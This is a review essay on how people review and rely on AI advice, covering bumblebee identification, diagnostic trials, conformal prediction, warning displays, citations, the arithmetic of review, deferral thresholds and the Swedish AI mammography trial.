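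Beck and colleagues also varied the task. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, and neither did making the AI's first three figures all right or all wrong. Workers who had to supply the correct number for each rejected figure made fewer rejections. The researchers take this as evidence that extra work discourages people from correcting AI. But these workers also made fewer false corrections, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. The extra step may have deterred careless rejections as much as useful ones.

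The second study found little sign that wrong suggestions misled people. Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, added an image classifier to a website where volunteers practice identifying British bumblebees from photographs. The classifier suggested three species and explained how to tell them apart. If volunteers entered features they saw, such as the order of the stripes, the website replaced any suggestion that didn't match. They could also ignore the suggestions and choose any of the 22 species.

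| Photographs | Volunteers correct without AI | Volunteers correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set, right species among the AI's first three | 65% | 69% |
| Easy set, right species not among them | 35% | 41% |
| Difficult set, right species among the AI's first three | 50% | 65% |
| Difficult set, right species not among them | 59% | 59% |

Volunteers did no worse with AI even when its first three suggestions were all wrong. The design may have helped, because entering features made volunteers look closely at the bee and could bring the right species onto the list. After each answer, the website also showed them whether they were right, which rarely happens in real fieldwork.

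The benefit is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Sharma and colleagues mostly compared people who used the website before it added AI in 2020 with people who used it afterward, rather than assigning volunteers at random, and the later users could turn the AI off. The AI's first three suggestions omitted the right species for only 18 photographs. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 46.7% for the difficult set without AI, which is impossible if volunteers got 50% of one part right and 59% of the other.

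The researchers also combined each volunteer's answer with the classifier's, using a formula that accounted for which species each tended to confuse. The combined answer was right 66% of the time, more often than when either the volunteer or the classifier had the final say. This method would work only if the volunteers kept forming their own opinions, because answers copied from the classifier would add no information.

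Neither study tested professional ecologists or wildlife managers, and the experts in the Conservation Evidence study answered without seeing the models' answers. So none of this research shows how often a professional would follow a wrong recommendation from a language model. Scientists have warned of this danger. The University of Cambridge's *To save nature, AI needs our help*, for example, compares it to following a satellite navigation system in the wrong direction.

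Results from studies of doctors may not apply to conservationists. A conservation plan usually takes longer to prepare than a diagnosis, and colleagues, funders or local people may object to it before anyone acts. A reserve manager who knows the site well may also reject a plan that would persuade someone unfamiliar with it. But ecologists may wait years to learn whether an action worked, and many other things can change a population in the meantime.

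An experiment like the one with dermatologists, but with managers revising their own plans, would provide better evidence. Researchers would need to include some errors that only someone who knew the habitat could catch, since the emissions study suggests that reviewers are most likely to miss these.

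## Showing uncertainty, reasons and sources to the user

People who review AI advice can't check everything, so they need some sign of which answers to doubt. Developers have tried showing how confident the system is, why it gave its answer, or which sources support it. A good display leads people to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often.

### Conformal prediction

Showing users a system's own confidence can mislead them if that confidence is too high. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, people became more overconfident when they saw a language model's stated confidence as well as its answer. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and uses cases with known answers to decide how large the set should be, so it doesn't need the system's stated confidence to be accurate.

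Suppose a wildlife agency has 99 photographs that experts have labeled, and it wants sets that contain the right species 90% of the time.

1. The agency runs its classifier on the 99 photographs and gives each one an error score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct species. If the classifier put a 70% probability on "badger" and the animal is a badger, the score is 0.30.
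2. It sorts the scores and finds the 90th smallest. (The position is the target multiplied by one more than the number of labeled cases, 0.9 × 100, rounded up if necessary.) Suppose this score is 0.85.
3. For each new photograph, it calculates the same score for every species on the classifier's list and shows all those that score 0.85 or less. These are the species with a probability of at least 15%.

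A photograph scored as 70% badger, 20% fox and 6% cat would be labelled "badger or fox". A blurred one scored as 35%, 30% and 20% would be labelled "badger, fox or cat".

The method works because, if the new photograph comes from the same mix as the other 99, its true score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. The set includes the right species whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance. The 90% chance holds even with a poor classifier, but its higher error scores raise the cutoff and make the sets longer.

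The 90% is an average, though, and can hide large differences. Suppose 95% of the photographs show common species, and the sets contain the right species for 94% of those. The overall rate would still be 90% if the sets were right for only 14% of the photographs of rare species. In the same way, a hospital whose sets are right for 90% of its patients can't promise a 90% chance to a patient with an unusual disease. The rate also depends on which cases the experts happened to label. With 99 labeled cases, it would usually fall between 84% and 95%.

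The agency could calculate a separate cutoff for each species, but for a 90% target it would need at least nine labeled photographs of each. With exactly nine, the cutoff is the worst of the nine scores. If a species has fewer than nine, as rare species are most likely to, the method can't rule it out.

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the labeled ones. If the agency moves its cameras to a forest with different animals, a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the labeled cases' scores, and the sets may contain the right species far less than 90% of the time. A species that isn't on the classifier's list can't appear in any set.

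Conformal prediction also works for numerical estimates. Hobor and colleagues used it to correct language models' overly narrow ranges. They scored each estimate by dividing its distance from the truth by the width of the model's stated range. Suppose the cutoff for this score is 1.5, and a model estimates that 20% of people have a condition, with a range of 15% to 25%. The corrected range is 20% plus or minus 15 points, or 5% to 35%. The team had at most 30 questions per dataset for finding each model's cutoff. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the cutoff is the largest of the 30 scores, so a model's single worst miss determined the width of all its corrected ranges on that dataset, which may be one reason they were so wide.

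A set also can't replace an action threshold. The treatment threshold in the earlier sepsis example was 4.8%, but a 90% set omits the right answer in one case in ten, so a set that leaves out sepsis is not a reason to withhold treatment. A hospital could choose a higher target for dangerous diseases, but its sets would get longer.

Long sets are at least a real warning that the model may be wrong. Hobor and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues in which the size of a language model's sets was strongly related to its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Results from ordinary fixed-length lists give some reason for caution about whether people will use these sets well.

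Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, ranked, with a short justification for each. The right diagnosis was on the list in 16 cases and at the top in 13. Yet this group scored only 2.5 percentage points higher than radiologists working without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When the top diagnosis was wrong, 63% to 80% of the group's answers matched it, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. When radiologists saw a single diagnosis and it was wrong, 25% to 31% of their answers matched it.

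Many radiologists seem to have treated the top item as the recommendation and ignored the other four. However, GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in the two formats, so the wrong answers at the top of the lists may have been more tempting. A conformal set sorted by probability could also lead users to focus on the top item. The bumblebee volunteers, by contrast, did no worse when all three suggested species were wrong.

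### Warnings and traffic lights

A simpler display tells users how reliable the system is and flags answers that look doubtful. Qazi and colleagues, whose first trial found that planted errors misled physicians trained in AI, tested such a display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors.

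The trial's control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a two-part warning. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also had a numerical rating and a colored light next to it, based on the average confidence of three language models from different families. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only if all three models' confidence was 100%.

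Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (range 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is substantial given that planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points in the team's first trial, although the two trials compared different things.

The gain doesn't prove that physicians became more selective. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a physician who trusted all of ChatGPT's advice less would also have avoided many errors. With a system that is wrong in one case out of 20, the same general distrust would do more harm than good. The warning's reminder and light also appeared together, so either one might have worked alone.

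The light's task was probably easier than it would be in a clinic. The researchers had planted the errors, so other language models had a good chance of spotting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may make the same one, as they often did in the test by Kelly and colleagues. One of the three models in the registered plan was GPT-5.1 itself.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested reminders that AI can make mistakes, without any signal about individual cases. Participants pretended to be clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A fictitious AI labeled 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one type. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The 175 participants in the first experiment were university students, and those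 in the other two were adults recruited online.

The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
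| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the only clear difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and students who got no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the samples with AI advice. The difference between students who were told the error rate and students who were told the accuracy could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that stating the error rate works better.

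The message seemed to make the students more selective, since they followed less of the wrong advice and did just as well as the others when the AI was right. But they could check every answer by looking at the colors, whereas a doctor who reads that a system is wrong 20% of the time usually can't easily tell which answers are wrong. Knowing the error rate was also not enough. Students who got no figure guessed it most accurately, at 22% when the true rate was 17%, and still followed the most wrong advice.

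The third experiment repeated the second experiment's warning, but this time it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Both groups with AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people working alone. Once the AI was off, the warned group made fewer errors than the unwarned group, but the difference was not significant. A one-sentence warning at the start of a session is easy to add, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it.

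### Explanations that expose or hide a fault

An explanation should help because a bad reason can reveal a bad answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. HealthDay News (2023) reports that clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, as a baseline, and others with AI predictions. Some clinicians also saw images marking what the model had relied on.

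Ordinary AI models improved the clinicians' accuracy by up to 4.4 percentage points, but deliberately biased models reduced it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, when a model was biased, the marked images explaining its predictions correctly and plainly showed that it was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The images still did not help the clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy. Perhaps the clinicians didn't understand what the marks meant, or didn't know how much to discount the prediction.

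Language models explain answers in words, which are easier to follow than marks on an image. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's prediction, in an experiment that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. One group saw the prediction with only the AI's confidence. Each of the other three saw it with a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

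In the first part, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each spot was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI, but the effect depended heavily on whether the AI was right.

| Display | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
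|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice both grow with each row down the table, in nearly the same proportion. With any of the four displays, people would have stopped benefiting once the AI was wrong in about 37% to 39% of cases. The explanations therefore made people rely on the AI more without making them much better at judging when to rely on it.

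When an AI is accurate, relying on it more helps on average. The written explanation did best overall, though the overall differences between displays could be due to chance. But an average gives the same weight to a missed melanoma as to a false alarm over a mole. Accuracy on moles rose by 11.1 points, which implies a rise of only about one point on melanomas, where an error could be fatal.

GPT-4V's explanations rarely described features that weren't there. More often, they interpreted an ambiguous feature as support for the AI's prediction. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. The mole was uneven, and this is a real sign of melanoma. The explanation was unlikely to expose the error because a second model had written it to justify the first model's prediction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may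 have encouraged a confident tone. When the AI was right, even explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor persuaded people more than poor heat maps did.

In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph alone. Their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong AI predictions hardly lowered their accuracy, and MIT's account of the study, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, also reports that wrong advice did not mislead clinicians.

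This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians had few right answers that wrong advice could change. They saw wrong predictions for roughly 380 photographs. If they were as accurate on those as on the rest, they would have been right about only 44 without help. Only about half of the physicians recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. That leaves perhaps 22 right answers that researchers could have seen change after wrong advice, compared with 569 from the dermatologists in Küper's experiment.

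Medical students who did the same task were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be wrong every time the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues call such people "deferential" and report that they were also less accurate before seeing any advice. But this label also covers anyone who would have misjudged those photographs without advice, so part of that link follows from the definition itself.

Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points and the bare prediction raised it by 25.8, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not significant. Without AI, physicians' confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. Even when the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy better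 with written explanations than with the other displays. Physicians who are less confident in the cases they get wrong can better judge when to order a test or ask a colleague, which can prevent harm even if their first answer is no better.

### Seeing the AI's advice first

Xu and colleagues also had some participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw it first and later reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way.

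The share of "deferential" people was higher when the advice came first. Among members of the public, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group shown written explanations. But the study split 153 physicians between four displays and two orders, so each group had about 19 people, and a 19-point difference is equivalent to three or four physicians.

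*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that clinicians who saw the advice first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it". The published abstract, which Stanford University reproduces, states only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The effect is plausible, since it is hard to form an independent opinion after reading someone else's, but this experiment is not strong evidence for it.

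### Explanations for specialists

Spitzer and colleagues got a better result when they showed a third group of radiologists GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning leading up to a diagnosis. This group scored 12.2 points higher than radiologists without AI (range 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Reasoning of this kind might help specialists more than a justification that a model adds afterward. GPT-4's reasoning was faulty in every case where its diagnosis was wrong, so radiologists always had a mistake to find. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations helped the radiologists find these mistakes. But 30% of answers from radiologists who saw explanations matched the AI's wrong diagnoses, about the same as among those who saw only the diagnosis. The benefit therefore more likely came from cases where the AI's advice was right.

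Some of the advantage may also have arisen because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (16 of the 20 cases) than when it gave a single answer (15). The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was not statistically significant when they considered only cases where every format was equally right or wrong, but these may be the cases where help matters least.

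*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an experiment with 76 dermatologists, found a smaller benefit. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless spots that dermatologists classified correctly, was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse, and 22 did the same. Explanations can evidently help specialists a little on average, but a clinic can't assume they will help every specialist.

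### Citations and the CORA study

Unlike explanations, citations let a reader check the AI's answer against a text that the AI did not write. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well physicians do this. They built CORA, a retrieval-augmented system that answers from medical texts and shows the passages it used.

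Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answers with the passages it drew on from guidelines and a textbook, and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. They could then change their own answers.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions, with 110 answers changing from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. The table shows what happened when the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

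| Physician's view of the passages | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None did | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians gave up their own answer 77% of the time if CORA was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong, so they could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians treated the match in subject as proof.

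When no passage seemed to support CORA's advice, the physicians were almost never misled by wrong advice, but they also rejected 33 of 50 corrections they needed. CORA was right in two-thirds of these disagreements, so the physicians would have done better by switching to its answer, provided all the errors were equally serious.

The physicians' judgments of the passages helped indicate whether CORA was right. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting passage and 65.8% of the time when they didn't, so it made sense to rely more on well-supported advice. Doing so corrected 93 answers and introduced 15 new errors. That is a good trade-off on an exam, but possibly a bad one in a clinic if one of the 15 errors were a missed cancer.

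The figures of 34.8% and 92.0% come from only 23 and 25 decisions, respectively. The plausible range is 17% to 53% for the first and 79% to 100% for the second. These ranges don't overlap, so there is probably a real difference, but its size is very uncertain.

The contrast also does not show that supportive-looking citations caused physicians to switch. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see support in the passages and to switch. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA or saw CORA's answers without citations. The counts imply that six right answers became wrong even though CORA had agreed with them, so some of the changes were second thoughts rather than switches to CORA's answer.

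The conditions were also more favorable than those of ordinary practice. The physicians had to rate every passage, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original collection. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. In practice, a busy doctor might see a citation to a respected journal and never open it. Chanda and colleagues mention earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' trust in a language model's answers.

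Searching for sources also made the answers more accurate, as in the Conservation Evidence test. On questions from recent case reports, again counting only those where the search found enough evidence, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2% for Gemma 3, a fairly weak model, and from 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5. A hospital could therefore have good reason to choose a system that searches the literature even if its doctors never read the citations.

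### Which displays make people more selective

The traffic light is the most promising of these displays, because its information is specific to the case and comes partly from models that did not write the advice. However, the evidence for it comes from a single trial, in which half of the advice was wrong. Conformal sets also vary from case to case and have a mathematical guarantee of how often they contain the truth, but the guarantee doesn't cover what a person will pick from them.

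General warnings mostly lower trust. They made people more selective about which advice to trust in a task where anyone could see the right answer by looking, but even that effect did not reliably recur. Written explanations mostly raise trust among the public. They may be worth giving to physicians, mainly because they helped physicians judge when they were right, rather than because of any proven effect on accuracy. Citations helped most when physicians read a cited passage and found it inadequate, although they then rejected too much good advice.

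Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how accompanying passages change what physicians do with right and wrong advice. Researchers would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only share its subject, passages that contradict it, or no passages. Most studies don't separate the effects of right advice from those of wrong advice. In a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, which Chanda and colleagues cite, more than 95% used accuracy as their main measure.

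All of these experiments used medical tasks, but wildlife surveys could show their sources too. If each record included a link to its photograph or recording, an ecologist who doubted a map could check the evidence.

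## Human review, and which cases need it

None of these displays reliably gets people to reject wrong advice, so the usual last safeguard is to have a person review the AI's output before anyone acts on it. But reviewers can also overrule correct advice, and when the AI is accurate, they have many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

### When a reviewer improves the results

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers and 95 are right. A reviewer fixes 60% of the wrong answers but also changes 3% of the right ones to something wrong. The reviewer therefore corrects 3 answers and spoils 2.85, so 100 reviews produce a net gain of 0.15 correct answers.

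In general, if a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the reviewer fixes and s the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils, then

gain from review = (1 − a) × r − a × s

and review raises accuracy only when

r / s > a / (1 − a)

When an AI is 95% accurate, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The reviewer in the example just meets this condition, at 20 times. If an update raised the AI's accuracy to 98%, the required ratio would rise to 49, and the same reviewer would fix 1.2 answers and spoil 2.94. A hospital could therefore lose accuracy by keeping a review step that used to help.

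Real reviewers can fall well short of this standard. In Küper's experiment, dermatologists reached the right answer in 490 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong (44%) and the wrong answer in 1,251 of the 4,237 cases where it was right (30%). The first rate was about 1.5 times the second, but with an AI of that accuracy, it had to be 3.8 times the second to meet the standard. The study's strict scoring makes the dermatologists look worse than they were, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

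Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. In the earlier sepsis example, a missed case counted as 20 units of loss and an unneeded treatment as one. Suppose the same reviewer checks 100 answers of "no sepsis" and 100 of "sepsis", with five wrong in each group. In the "no sepsis" group, the reviewer corrects three missed cases, which prevents 60 units of loss, and treats 2.85 healthy patients, which adds 2.85. In the "sepsis" group, the reviewer prevents three unneeded treatments, which avoids 3 units of loss, but withholds treatment from 2.85 patients who need it, which adds 57.

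This reviewer should check only the "no sepsis" answers. A hospital could apply the same idea by letting one doctor start treatment against the AI's advice but requiring two to withhold it. The costs run the other way for a machine that poisons feral cats, where a reviewer should be able to cancel a shot but not order one. Reviewers' time has a cost too, so the full condition for review to be worthwhile is

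(1 − a) × r × harm avoided by a fix > a × s × harm done by a spoiled answer + cost of one review

### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial of a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to work with doctors. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case along with their answers and could revise them. The AI was also supposed to compare its answers with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticize each diagnosis.

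| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors with AI did significantly better than doctors with ordinary references, whether they gave their own answer before or after seeing the AI's. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the skin-disease experiment in *Nature Medicine* also found similar final accuracy in either order. Doctors who answered first were fairly selective about what they changed. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, with 102 points gained and 13 lost.

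Even so, doctors using the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. The trial can't show whether the doctors made the AI's results slightly better or worse, because the AI's score comes from only 30 answers, five for each case. The scoring was also somewhat arbitrary, because the AI listed seven next steps without ranking them and the researchers graded the first three.

The cases came from the earlier trial, in which ordinary access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the structured way doctors and AI worked together. This is plausible, but their doctors also knew the technology better. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a similar pattern in a trial of treatment decisions, where doctors with GPT-4 scored higher and took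 longer than doctors without it, but did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

### The case for letting AI decide alone

If a doctor's review adds nothing measurable to an AI's answer, a hospital could skip the review to save the doctor's time. Skipping it might also prevent harm, because a patient whose doctor rejects correct advice, as the dermatologists often did, is as badly off as one whose doctor follows wrong advice. GPT-4 is several generations old, and as models improve, the ratio a reviewer has to achieve rises. Doctors are unlikely to get better at spotting errors at the same pace.

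AI already works alone in some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and no specialist checked its readings. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Where there are too few eye specialists, requiring review could leave many people unscreened. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did (range 93% to 104%).

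Averages like these can hide poor performance on unusual cases, which is the most common argument for keeping a doctor involved. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI model gave good treatment advice overall but did worse in complex cases. The study also tested 228 physicians on complex cases, and they often did poorly too. For the same patient, they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments out of 14 to 16 options, so they can't all have made the best choice. A difficult case is therefore a reason to involve a doctor only if the doctor would do better than the AI, perhaps by examining the patient or ordering a test.

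Some evidence suggests that doctors can filter AI advice well. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed 50.5% of guideline recommendations unaided and 70.0% after reviewing an AI's suggestions, with very few harmful changes. One of them rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. But nine doctors is a very small sample, and agreement with guidelines is weak evidence of good decisions for patients whom the guidelines don't fit.

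Another argument for human review is that a person and an AI have different blind spots, so each can catch errors that the other misses. This works only if they judge the case independently. When the AI in Everett's trial had seen a doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of a sample of cases, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In matched cases where it had not seen them, the figure was 3%. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) conclude that a clinician's input can steer an AI toward correct advice or harmful advice (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*).

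A doctor who enters a suspected diagnosis and gets the same one back from an AI may take this as confirmation, when the AI is partly repeating what the doctor told it. Software could prevent this by having the AI analyze the case before it receives the doctor's opinion, and by having the doctor record that opinion before seeing the AI's.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that no AI system should produce a final, unreviewable clinical outcome. This argument is based on accountability, so it applies whether the AI or the human reviewer is more accurate. Before buying a system, a health institution should confirm that a patient or clinician can have a person review its output before anyone acts on it.

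This is a right to review on request, which costs much less than reviewing every case but protects fewer people, because many may never ask. In the nursing-home lawsuit, for example, the families allege that hardly any patients appeal. If every case must be reviewed, a doctor may have to approve hundreds of AI outputs a day without time to check them. Whatever oversight the law requires, that doctor takes on responsibility for the errors without preventing many of them.

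### Deferral and abstention

A hospital can also have people review only some cases. With deferral, a fixed rule passes a case to a person when the AI system's confidence is too low, and the system answers the rest. With abstention, the system declines to answer or gives a less specific answer, such as "pipistrelle" when it can't tell which of two pipistrelle species made a call. Bokov and colleagues cite work on medical texts which found that abstention can make a system more reliable. But abstention helps a patient only if someone else is available to answer the question.

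The usual rule compares the system's confidence with a threshold. Suppose an error costs C, and the AI's answer has a probability p of being right. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If a person would get such a case wrong with probability h, and a review costs k, then passing the case on has an expected cost of h × C + k. Deferral is cheaper when

1 − p > h + k / C

Suppose experts get 10% of such cases wrong and the burden of a review is a fiftieth of the harm of an error. The system should then defer to an expert when its chance of being wrong is above 12%, that is, when its confidence is below 88%. If errors were much more harmful, the confidence threshold would rise toward 90% but never pass it, because above 90% the expert is more likely to be wrong than the AI.

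This rule needs confidence figures that match reality, so an agency should set the threshold using its own cases with known answers. Suppose it tests a species classifier on 1,000 photographs that experts have already identified, with these results:

| Classifier's confidence | Photographs | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 588 (98%) |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 225 (90%) |
| Below 80% | 150 | 90 (60%) |

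Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. If the classifier answers every case, its accuracy is 90.3%. If it defers cases below 80% confidence, coverage falls to 85% and accuracy on the photographs it answers rises to 95.6%. If it defers cases below 95% confidence, coverage falls to 60% and accuracy rises to 98%. A seller can therefore advertise a higher accuracy by having the system answer fewer cases.

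The agency needs to know how accurate the final data will be, including the photographs that people identify. If its reviewers get 90% of the deferred photographs right, then 948 of the 1,000 final identifications are right under either rule. Under the stricter rule, they review 250 more photographs without improving accuracy, because they are no better than the classifier on those.

Ammar and colleagues recommend setting such performance thresholds in advance, ideally with the people who will use the results. This makes it harder to choose a threshold just because it gives a convenient answer. The agency would also have to repeat the test after every major software update.

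### The Swedish mammography trial

The large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography tested a form of deferral in ordinary screening. European programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the trial's AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously false.

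The software's makers calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level. The threshold for a second reader was therefore based on a share of the workload rather than an estimate of the consequences of errors. In practice, only 7.2% of examinations scored 10.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January. The main result was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

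| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the new method as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise. They did rule that out, but they did not show that the new method prevents interval cancers.

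The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but, judging by the rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have done any harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade in situ growths did not increase, which is reassuring. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

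The trial also changed two things at once. One radiologist instead of two read most scans, and radiologists could see the risk scores and, for scans that scored 8 or more, marks on suspicious spots. Removing a reader would not by itself reveal more cancers, so the scores and marks probably account for the gain. A hospital that copied the deferral rule without the scores and marks might do worse.

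Radiologists still made an important contribution by recalling only 38.9% of the women whom the software had flagged as highest risk. Recalling all of them would have added hundreds of recalls, many of them for healthy women. Instead, the number of false positives was almost the same in the two groups, at 772 and 765. The radiologists also kept some independence from the software, since they were told to finish reading a scan before turning on the software's marks, although they could see the scan's risk score from the start.

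Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. Two programs in other countries had similar results, though neither assigned women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening of German women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

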